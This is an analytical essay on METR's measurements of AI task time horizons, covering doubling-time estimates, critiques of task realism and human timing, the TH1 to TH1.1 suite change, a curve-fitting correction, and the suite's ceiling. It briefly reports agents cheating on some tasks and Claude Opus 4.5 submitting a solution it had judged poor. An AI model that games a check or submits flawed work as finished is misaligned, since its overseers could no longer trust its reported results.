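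METR repeated its task-horizon analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues for which annotators had estimated how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. The doubling time for models from late 2023 through 2024 was about 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks. METR then timed contractors on four issues estimated to take less than 15 minutes, and they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating the time needed for easy issues had made older models look weaker than they were, which made later progress look faster.

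More timing would help, but it takes a lot of labor. According to a reply in the forum thread *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the incomplete set of human times for HCAST and RE-Bench already took several researcher-years. There are also few tasks of any kind between one and four hours, the range that frontier models passed through in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14. The post adds that the topic of each is public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter on the post responded that the case for exponential growth also rests on the six preceding years and on similar trends in other datasets. That is a good defense of the long-run trend, but it gives less support to a claim about acceleration in 2025, which depends on those few tasks.

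### Witkin's critique

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the series provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. A reader commenting at Transformer, which published the article, suggested that the graph must contain some information and that the useful question is how much. Witkin replied that people shouldn't update on it at all. He accepts that AI is getting better at software engineering but thinks there is too much noise to tell how fast.

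Witkin begins with the tasks, relying largely on a list of their features from METR's own paper. A program scores the work, there are no other agents to deal with, resources are rarely scarce, single mistakes seldom have serious consequences, and the environment changes only when the agent changes it. METR also rated its tasks for how closely they match the messiness of real work, and no model in the paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

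METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than real work. In its note on limitations, it adds that it is hard to write automatically gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world ability, because developers can train their models on anything a program can grade. The 30% figure reflects length as well as messiness, since METR's messier tasks also tend to be longer and models would do worse on them for that reason alone. It also measures only the level of performance, for models released up to early 2025, which can be low even while models improve rapidly.

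Witkin also objects that some models may have seen the answers. About 34% of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions. He could identify 35 of the 46 task families that METR used, and found that 11 of these had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. A model that has memorized a solution may succeed without the skill the task is supposed to test.

METR has since checked part of this. About 15% of its suite is publicly available, and leaving those tasks out makes little difference to most models' 50% horizons. The exception is Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon drops by 40%. That would reduce it from 12 hours to about 7, not far above GPT-5.2's 6 hours, and remove most of the jump that made progress seem to accelerate in February 2026. METR attributes the drop to the model's high scores on RE-Bench, which it thinks are legitimate. The check may miss some of the tasks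 that worry Witkin, since a private task can involve a problem whose solution is available elsewhere.

Witkin considers the human times a much bigger problem than either of these. The HCAST team recruited 140 people, mainly through the professional networks of METR's employees, and each attempted about four tasks. He calculates that METR has around three successful attempts per task, and argues that nobody can generalize from three people in the same social circle to software engineers as a whole.

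Rein told AXRP that METR wants people who would plausibly do such work in real life, since the time a random passer-by needs would be uninteresting. It therefore doesn't need the average of all software engineers. METR also found that adding random errors to the human times hardly changed the trend. Its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, and even an error that grew with task length would be small by comparison. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this. So the small sample makes it hard to tell whether a particular horizon is three hours or six, but it matters little for the trend since 2019. It matters more for a trend that covers only a year or two, because the range of task lengths is much narrower.

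Witkin also objects that METR paid people by the hour, so slow workers earned more. They received $50 to $100 an hour, plus two possible bonuses. Anyone who succeeded got half their hourly rate times the average time spent on the task, and the fastest person got the full rate times that average. For a task that takes four hours on average, a person paid $75 an hour would earn an extra $150 for succeeding and another $300 for being the fastest. Taking an extra hour would earn only $75. The scheme therefore gave people a reason to work slowly unless they had a real chance of coming first. METR hasn't published a comparison with a different pay scheme, which would show how large the effect is. If the scheme slowed people by the same proportion on tasks of every length, the doubling time would still be correct.

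Most of Witkin's points cast more doubt on the individual horizon estimates than on the long-run trend, and his conclusion that the graph should change nobody's mind goes too far. His doubts about the human task times matter more for the recent acceleration, where METR's staff share some of them.

### Do messier tasks show a slower trend?

In the original paper, METR tested whether models were improving only on clean problems, since the series would then be weak evidence of progress on research. Two contractors and a researcher rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a task presented an unusual situation, whether an early mistake could do permanent damage, and whether the agent had no way to check its own answer. A task's messiness score is the number of yes answers.

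The average messiness score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict, and each additional point lowered the success rate by about 8% of the predicted value. But agents improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks. Among tasks of less than an hour, success rates had risen by about 40 percentage points since January 2023 in both the messier and the cleaner half.

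This is encouraging for the trend, but only within a narrow range. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, above every task in the suite. If the 8% penalty stayed linear, the success rate on a task scoring 9 would be about 47% lower than on an average task of the same length, and success at 15 would be almost impossible. There is no reason to expect the penalty to stay linear that far out, but the estimate does show that much of the gap between METR's tasks and actual research lies outside the range this test covered.

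Messiness can affect people and AI agents differently. METR took a task that involves finding a fact in a folder of documents, replaced the file names with meaningless ones, and made the question vaguer. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, while o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for those exact words, found nothing and guessed. Without that clue, it searched more broadly and was more likely to find the right document.

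### Other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) extended the comparison to nine existing benchmarks. METR ran almost no new experiments and instead used scores that others had published, along with whatever information it could find about how long each question takes a person. For some benchmarks only an overall score was available, so METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as on its own suite, with a slope of 0.6, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. For instance, if every question took people an hour and a model answered 77% of them correctly, its horizon would be four hours. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of the full method's, and always within a factor of two.

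| Kind of work | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website as a person would | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla's self-driving software) | measured by a different method | about 20 months |

METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. On its own suite, the time horizon has doubled about every four months since 2024, a rate near the middle of the domains it compared. Time horizons differ enormously between domains, though, and driving improved several times more slowly than programming. Part of the gap in computer use may come from inaccurate mouse clicks, which one benchmark's creators blamed for 75% of failures.

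The idea of a time horizon doesn't fit some kinds of work. Models answer questions about hour-long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones, so a video's length barely predicts its difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether o1 could do it. This surprised METR because the jobs seem similar to its own tasks and higher-priced jobs should usually take longer.

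Witkin gives this comparison little weight because many of the human times are guesses by annotators, the tasks are just as artificial, and AI companies train their models hard for all of these benchmarks. The results could therefore agree because they share the same errors. METR admits much of this, and expects every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field. The comparison does counter the narrower suspicion that METR's programming tasks happened to show unusually fast progress. It doesn't show how fast AI is improving at work that companies don't train for and benchmarks don't cover. METR's examples are management and nursing, the two most common well-paid occupations in the United States.

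### Code that passes the tests

Automatically scored tasks may also leave out part of the job. METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compares automatic scoring with human review. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent never saw the tests that would check its code.

On average, 38% of the model's attempts passed the tests, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points, roughly as expected for a model with a horizon of about an hour. METR then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 issues by hand and found none that the project could accept as it was. Four of the reviewed attempts had passed the automatic tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes on average to finish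 each of these four, a third of the time the original developers had taken for the whole job.

The sample is small. If half of all passing solutions were acceptable, four in a row would still be unacceptable one time in 16. The two projects also have stricter standards than most software, METR used a basic scaffold, and its reviewers were not the projects' own developers. The study used a single model, so it can't show whether the gap is closing. But METR noticed that the agent made partial progress on documentation and testing, and suggests that these skills may be improving at a similar pace to core programming while lagging behind it.

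If the gap stays the same size, automatic scoring exaggerates every horizon but leaves the doubling time correct. But developers increasingly train models with rewards from automatic checks, and this training would improve the checkable part of the work first, widening the gap. The series would then show an acceleration that is much less noticeable to people who use the models for real work.

### From these tasks to AI research

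Much of the daily work at an AI company is writing and debugging code, running training experiments and making programs faster. METR's suite tests all of these skills, so its tasks are relevant to AI research. If the measurements are right, a shorter doubling time means that agents are improving faster at well-specified engineering tasks like these. The suite contains little that tests how well agents choose research questions or recognize misleading results.

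METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may take a person longer to sort out. To calculate how a longer horizon affects research speed, you would need to know how long people spend giving instructions, waiting and checking results when an AI with a given horizon helps them with a task of a given length. The task suite can't provide this information, so METR suggests getting it from screen recordings or logs from programming software.

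The parts of research that AI can't yet do would also limit the gain. Suppose that engineering of the kind METR tests takes up 60% of a research project, and that planning, judgment and waiting for computers take up the rest. If agents did all the engineering instantly and perfectly, the project would go two and a half times as fast. Further doublings of the horizon on METR's tasks would then not speed it up any more.

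## Keeping the series comparable when tasks and software change

METR calculates doubling times from models it tested years apart, and over those years it has changed its tasks, its testing software and the way it fits its curves. If one of these changes favors newer models, the trend line gets steeper without any model having improved.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that scores from successive benchmarks can't be joined into one trend. METR's scale of human working time should avoid this problem, because a new four-hour task can replace an old one, provided the two are about equally hard for an AI. If METR added four-hour tasks that happened to suit AI agents, models with horizons of a few hours would score higher, while a model with a five-minute horizon would still fail, so progress would appear to speed up.

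### From TH1 to TH1.1

When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1 in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. All the new tasks come from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks since the original paper. Of the altered tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human time and 13 got both. METR generally altered or removed a task because its description was confusing, its scoring had errors, or agents could easily cheat on it.

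The change more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon on the old tasks to 2.3 times on the new ones.

TH1.1 is largely a different test. Only 102 of its 228 tasks are unchanged, and up to 66 of those are SWAA questions that take a person a few seconds. Of the 162 longer tasks, 73 are new, and only 36 are unchanged if all the altered tasks were longer ones. METR says it had no rigid criteria for which tasks belong in the suite. Still, keeping broken tasks for continuity would have been worse.

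METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that already had them. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the scaffold that lets a model use tools. Others were so far behind the frontier when they came out that they were unlikely to affect the trend. The table gives the old and new horizons, in minutes, for seven of the re-estimated models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

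| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

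METR points out that the new estimates generally fall within the old intervals. This offers limited reassurance because the intervals show how far an estimate might move if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share many tasks, so the estimates should have moved much less than that. Even so, the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell just below its old interval.

The November 2023 version of GPT-4 has a large influence on how fast recent progress looks. During 2023, GPT-4's time horizon rose from 5.4 to 8.5 minutes on the old tasks (TH1) but only from 3.5 to 3.6 minutes on the new ones (TH1.1), which makes the growth afterwards look steeper. Measured from the November 2023 version to Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time is 147 days on TH1 and 116 on TH1.1. Most of the difference comes from the older model's lower time horizon on TH1.1.

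### New software at the same time

In the same update, METR switched its testing software from Vivaria, which it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute that many other evaluators use. To separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks, METR ran five models on the old TH1 tasks in both systems.

| Model | Vivaria, TH1 tasks | Inspect, TH1 tasks |
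|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, probably because its scaffold and prompts suited them. METR found no significant difference in task scores for the other three models. It also ran three models on the new tasks in both systems, and each model's two horizons nearly matched: 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3. METR concluded that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the changes.

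That is fair for most single models, but a small loss for an early model can still steepen the trend. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, the implied doubling time is 113 days with the old tasks and old software. Switching only the software reduces it to 102 days, and switching the tasks as well reduces it to 93. About half of this apparent speed-up comes from the software or from chance differences between runs. The closer match for GPT-4o on the new tasks suggests that chance played a part.

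Software may also help to explain the flat stretch in 2023. METR ran the original GPT-4 on the new tasks in Vivaria, shortly before the model was withdrawn, so Inspect did not cause its 35% fall. METR measured the November version's new horizon in Inspect. If that version lost 35% because of the tasks, as the original did, and another 35% because of the software, as GPT-4o did on the old tasks, its horizon would drop from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, which is what METR measured. The match could be a coincidence, since the estimate of the software effect comes from a single other model. Still, it is a reason to be wary of any argument that relies on the flat stretch in 2023.

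### GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5

On the TH1 tasks, the step from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 implied a doubling time of 102 days. *The Autonomous Frontier* calls this the fastest sustained improvement METR had recorded and suggests causes such as the newer model's extended thinking.

When METR measured both models again on TH1.1, the same step implied a doubling time of 188 days, close to the long-run trend. The record pace largely disappeared with the new tasks and software, which leaves little to explain by any feature of Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 was not among the five models METR tested on the old tasks in both software systems, so the published comparison can't show how much of GPT-5's 55% rise came from the tasks, the software or luck.

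The estimates were already uncertain on the old tasks, where the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to about 21. METR called the upper limit likely noise, according to *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* in The Decoder. On the new tasks, the ends of the two models' intervals are consistent with Claude Opus 4.5 having anywhere from about a third of GPT-5's horizon to six times it. The real uncertainty is smaller because the models share tasks, but one pair of models still establishes little. In METR's note on limitations, one of the original paper's main authors complains that many people overstate how precise the horizons are.

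*The Autonomous Frontier* also extrapolated from the pair, while warning that this was dangerous, and projected a ten-hour horizon by spring 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours that February, but its interval, from 5 to 66 hours, is too wide to support the original reading. It includes both the projected ten hours and the about seven hours that growth at the slower rate of one doubling in 188 days would have given by then.

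Estimates can change slightly even when the task suite keeps the same name. METR first estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. Its January 2026 table lists the same model at 173 minutes on TH1, 7% higher. The difference is trivial for the long-run trend, but it is a good part of the growth you would expect between two models released a month apart.

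### Joining old values to new ones

METR has no TH1.1 horizons for models from before 2023. To extend the trend back to 2019, it used the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and the new ones for later models. This hybrid trend has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as on the old tasks alone, though the points fit a straight line slightly less well.

The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, but the one since 2019 stayed the same because the horizons at the two ends of that longer period barely changed. GPT-2 kept its horizon of two seconds, and the 11% rise for Claude Opus 4.5 is only 0.15 of a doubling out of more than 13. GPT-4's horizon was lowered, but GPT-4 came out near the middle of the period, and lowering a point there shifts the fitted line down without tilting it much.

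Both calculations use the same numbers for the earliest points, so the unchanged doubling time of 196 days doesn't independently confirm the old trend. Economists face a similar problem when they change the basket of goods in a price index. They usually price both baskets for the same period and rescale one series to meet the other. METR didn't rescale, but if it had lowered the three early horizons by 35%, to match the fall in the original GPT-4's horizon, the doubling time implied by GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5 would have dropped from 187 days to 179.

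METR was probably right to leave the early values unchanged, because GPT-2's horizon depends on the SWAA questions that take a few seconds, and every task METR added was from HCAST. The transition changes the long-run doubling time by only a few percent. The estimate since 2023, the period in which people look for acceleration, is less robust.

### The correction of March 3, 2026

METR can handle a change in curve fitting more easily than a change of tasks. It has the record of successes and failures, so it can recalculate every horizon without rerunning any agents, even for models that no longer exist.

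The mistake it corrected in March 2026 concerned regularization, a common technique in which a penalty discourages a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. METR's method should choose the horizon h and the slope b that make an agent's results most probable. As Alexander Barry explains in his analysis for METR, the code instead maximized

C × (fit to the agent's results) − b²

with C set to 10. Steep curves have a large b, so the penalty made every curve flatter than the results alone would justify. METR raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

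For a strong model, a flatter curve means a longer 50% horizon. Such a model succeeds on most of the suite, so the data mainly fix the upper part of its curve, and the 50% point depends on how steeply the curve falls from there. Suppose an agent clearly succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6, its curve reaches 50% at 9.9 hours. If the penalty flattens the slope to 0.55, the curve reaches 50% at 11.5 hours. Correcting the slope would cut this agent's horizon by 14%.

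A weak model fails most of the suite, so the penalty shortens its 50% horizon instead of lengthening it. Models in between have many tasks on both sides of their horizon, which keep the 50% point in place. The correction therefore reduced recent horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of the suite, fell from 14 hours and 30 minutes to 11 hours and 59 minutes. The mistake had made 50% horizons too long for the strongest models and too short for the weakest, so progress looked slightly faster than it was. It had also made 80% horizons too short for all models.

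Barry then looked for other choices that could have a similar effect. In one test he changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR's curve starts from near-certain success on very short tasks, so fitting it to occasional failures on those tasks flattens the whole curve. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The same change made little difference to other models' 50% horizons.

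Barry tried about ten other ways of fitting the results. Most gave recent models a shorter 50% horizon, by up to 35%, and a longer 80% horizon, by up to 100%. Giving all models the same slope best predicted tasks left out of the fit, and would put Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly 8 hours and 20 minutes. Most of the alternatives stay within the very wide interval around the published 12 hours, so they don't show that the published figure is wrong. But the choice of fitting method can move the horizon of a model near the end of the suite by several hours while hardly affecting other models, which also makes a trend line through the newest models uncertain.

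Errors in the human times may have a similar effect. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' own estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are then likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, because overestimating a task's length moves it up the list. To gauge the effect, he added more random error to the times, watched how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to times without error. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to about 7 hours and 40 minutes but made no substantial difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5. Barry warns against relying on the exact numbers, and extrapolating outside the data is unreliable. The direction of the bias still matters, because lengthening only the newest horizons would make progress appear to accelerate.

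### A scaffold for each model

According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR tested most of the original models with a single scaffold, which it modified slightly for o1 and o1-preview. It now chooses a scaffold for each model.

METR mostly uses two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, receives the result and takes another. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated one.

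METR (2026) tested whether its general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, hold models back, since companies have put far more work into their own coding products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. On the new task suite, it ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, then repeatedly resampled the results to see how often each product came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have been somewhat worse, although the difference was not statistically significant.

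Judging by the logs, the products seem to have lacked an advantage because their makers designed them for people who check in on the work, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In a task that allowed a limited number of queries, it wasted most of them on a script that didn't print the answers.

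An agent also needs a large enough budget of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. METR allowed 8 million tokens per run for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Because the results for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code were still rising near the limit, METR repeated that test with 32 million, and the horizon barely changed. The study covers only two models, and GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 specialized for coding, might do better in Codex than GPT-5 does. METR doubts that it would more than double the horizon. Tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown major gains either.

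Using the same scaffold for every model would favor the models it happened to suit. In METR's preliminary tests, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so a single scaffold would have put one of them at a disadvantage. Over a longer period, a scaffold from 2023 would probably hold back newer models, and one designed for newer models may hold back older ones, as the results for GPT-4o in Inspect suggest. Choosing a scaffold for each model keeps the series measuring the same thing, the length of tasks a model can do with suitable tools. Likewise, METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens, which is better than giving every model the same number.

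This works only if METR tries about equally hard with every model. Suppose it found a scaffold that raised the newest model's horizon by 30% and didn't test it on older ones. With a doubling time of four months, the newest model would appear about six weeks ahead of the trend. If every model gained the same 30%, the doubling time would not change. METR's tests show no sign of a large bias, but they compare scaffolds only for recent models, so they can't show how much a modern scaffold might have improved GPT-4's performance.

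### What outsiders can check

The re-estimated models are the most useful safeguard, since without them nobody could have known how much the pace from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 depended on the test. METR also keeps the TH1 and TH1.1 series separate on its web page and dates each correction and addition, so readers can compare models within one version. Comparing GPT-5's old 138 minutes with a newer model's TH1.1 horizon, for example, would attribute gains from the change of suite to the newer model.

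METR publishes its analysis code and the results of its runs, which let ErnestScribbler recalculate the doubling time with different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. But most of the tasks are private to keep developers from training on them, so outsiders can refit the curves but generally can't rerun the agents. They depend on the comparisons METR chooses to make to see how changes to tasks or scaffolds affect the results.

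Those comparisons have to happen while the older models are still available. They will be needed again, because METR's *Progress Report* (2026) already describes TH1.1 as nearly saturated and calls for longer tasks. In November Kinniment and colleagues wrote that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Running a few models on both the old and new tasks, with the same software, would show how much of any change in the doubling time comes from the tasks. This will be hard to do well for the strongest models, because the old suite, which they have almost mastered, gives only an imprecise value to compare with the new one.

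## When models outgrow the longest tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs shorter tasks that the model mostly solves and longer ones that it mostly fails. METR had too few easy tasks at first, so it wrote the SWAA questions to give GPT-2 something it could solve. In 2026 it ran short of tasks that were hard enough for the models it was testing.

When models outgrow an ordinary benchmark, their scores bunch up near the top. Lee cites MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it, GPT-4o 88.7% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. A score much above 93% is impossible without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A time horizon has no such maximum. If an agent solved every task in METR's suite, a longer horizon would always fit its results better, so the estimate would grow without limit. An agent that still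 fails a few of the longest tasks gets a finite but very uncertain horizon, with most of the uncertainty on the upper side.

### Why the upper limit goes first

A simplified version of METR's curve makes the problem easy to calculate. If the slope is about 0.69, at the steep end of the range for real models, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon and the formula shrinks to

p = h / (h + t)

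where p is the chance of success, h the agent's 50% horizon and t the length of the task. An agent with a 48-hour horizon would then solve a 16-hour task 75% of the time, and one with a 96-hour horizon 86% of the time.

Suppose a suite has five 16-hour tasks and nothing longer, and an agent tries each one once and solves four. The second column of the table gives the chance of that result for agents with different horizons. The third column gives the chance of the combined result if the suite also has five 64-hour tasks and the agent solves one of them.

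| Agent's real horizon | Chance of solving exactly 4 of 5 16-hour tasks | Chance of solving exactly 1 of 5 64-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2% | 30% |
| 12 hours | 10% | 40% |
| 24 hours | 26% | 38% |
| 48 hours | 40% | 23% |
| 96 hours | 39% | 8% |
| 192 hours | 28% | 1% |
| 384 hours | 17% | 0.2% |

Four successes out of five on the 16-hour tasks make a 6-hour horizon very unlikely, but they don't distinguish a 48-hour horizon from a 96-hour one. They don't rule out 384 hours either, which fits the result better than 12 hours does. The failures on the 64-hour tasks set the upper limit, because an agent with a 192-hour horizon would almost never fail four of them.

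A real suite makes the lower limit even more reliable, because it has many more tasks of moderate length. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a suite with 31 tasks of eight hours or more. An agent with a 3-hour horizon would solve only 27% of 8-hour tasks, so an agent that solves most of those 31 very probably has a horizon longer than 3 hours.

Adding more short tasks doesn't help measure the horizon of a model that already almost always succeeds on them. If the slope of the curve is already known, the amount a run reveals about the horizon is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is greatest when p is one half and approaches zero as success becomes certain. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* uses Claude Opus 4.6's results to argue that the 82 shortest tasks, of up to 4 minutes each, add practically nothing. The model succeeded 98% of the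 time on those tasks and 94% of the time on tasks between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours long. By the formula, a run with a 98% chance of success carries 8% as much information as one with a 50% chance, and a run with a 94% chance carries 23%.

Failures on very short tasks still affect METR's estimate, though, because they flatten the whole curve, as Barry's test with Opus 4.6 showed. When there are too few long tasks, a strong model's horizon depends partly on its mistakes on tasks that take people a few minutes.

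### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

METR knew that it was running out of tasks long enough to measure new models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks used to measure the original horizons mostly took contractors 8 hours or less, and calls for much longer ones. The hardest tasks in the enlarged suite take people about 30 hours. In one, the agent has to repair the control program of a four-wheeled robot so that it follows curved paths quickly even when its wheels slip.

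Claude Opus 4.6 came out the same month and solved some of these hardest tasks. Its estimated horizon is about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, which extends 1.3 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above it. Rein had warned that the measurement was extremely noisy, and his colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate, then 14 and a half hours, to something like 8 or 20. With a doubling time of four months, going from 8 to 20 hours takes more than five months.

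The raw results show how little the suite could establish about Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a member of METR's staff, counts 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people longer than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Its average success rate on these tasks could therefore be anywhere from about 21%, if it almost never solved the other ten, to about 74%, if it almost always did. If all 19 took people 16 hours, the simplified formula would give horizons of 4 and 45 hours for those two rates. METR has the result of every run and can calculate the average more precisely, but it still comes from only 19 tasks.

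The essay suggests that agents' real ability is greater than the measured horizon implies. By then, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and had converted a very large game to run on another system, jobs that would take one person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than most people expected. Such projects are some evidence that agents can do long tasks, but they have unusually exact specifications, and people hear more about the attempts that went well.

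In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. On the same day METR added a notice to the page that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite."

"At least 16 hours" is consistent with an interval that starts at 8.5 hours because the two address different problems. The interval shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite, and a different selection could have produced a lower number. "At least" means that the suite can't distinguish a 16-hour horizon from a much longer one.

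The interval for Mythos Preview is also narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, although Mythos Preview is closer to the suite's ceiling. METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from its existing tasks and runs and estimating the horizon from each sample. The narrower interval doesn't make the Mythos Preview estimate the better measurement, because none of these samples can include a task harder than the hardest one in the suite.

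Neither model can therefore show whether the pace changed in early 2026. Compared with Opus 4.6's 12 hours, a horizon of 16 hours would be less than half a doubling, 55 hours would be more than two doublings, and 8.5 hours would be a decline.

### Marcus and the room left at 80%

When the Mythos result appeared, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph. Marcus called this a red herring. He argued that Mythos had outgrown the tasks only at the arbitrary threshold of 50% success, and that they left plenty of room to measure improvement at 80% and even more at 95%.

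Naam was right about the 80% horizon. The chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* shows an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Mythos Preview, and METR has 31 tasks at least twice that long, so METR could have kept using the same suite to report 80% horizons for stronger models.

That would have delayed the problem by eight months if horizons doubled every four months, because going from 4 hours to 16, where METR stops trusting its suite, takes two doublings. The 80% figure also comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% figure, so it shares the curve's problems. Some of the alternative fits Barry tried doubled the 80% horizons of recent models.

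Requiring a higher success rate would give shorter horizons, so models would take longer to outgrow the tasks, but those horizons would be harder to measure. According to the simplified formula, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 95% horizon of about 50 minutes and a 99% horizon of just under 10 minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks with almost no faults. Such tasks are harder to design and to time people on, and the result would depend more on METR's choice of method.

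It takes many runs to distinguish a 99% success rate from a 97% one. A model with a 99% success rate fails once in 100 runs on average. A model with a 97% success rate fails three times as often, but still has about a one-in-five chance of failing at most once in 100 runs.

METR still expects a similar trend at higher success rates, while Marcus objects that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. The similar trends at 50% and 80% are evidence that reliability has improved, but they are weaker evidence about the 99% horizon. A model may fail one easy task in a hundred because it misreads an instruction or a tool stops working, and such failures may not decline at the same rate as those caused by a lack of skill on hard tasks.

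The value of a 50% success rate depends on who checks the work. A reader who replied to Marcus pointed out that a developer can run an agent, keep the good results and discard the rest. For a company that sends the output directly to customers, the same failure rate would be a disaster. AI research looks more like the developer's case, if checking a result takes much less time than producing it. That is easier to assume for a one-hour task than for a week-long one.

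Marcus also thinks that using tasks of a day or two biases the results in the models' favor, because a software engineer may be responsible for projects that last months or years. This part of his objection and the ceiling problem both call for longer tasks.

### What longer tasks cost

METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. One attempt gives a weak baseline, so METR might want three successful ones. If half of all attempts failed, as often happened on its longer tasks, it would need about six attempts to get them. Those would cost $48,000 for one task and nearly a million dollars for twenty, before any bonuses. The total would be somewhat lower if some people gave up early.

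*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the problem is easy to fix and that METR has the money to do it. Lee thinks recruitment is a bigger obstacle. A 160-hour task is four weeks of full-time work, and he suspects that many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to attempt one.

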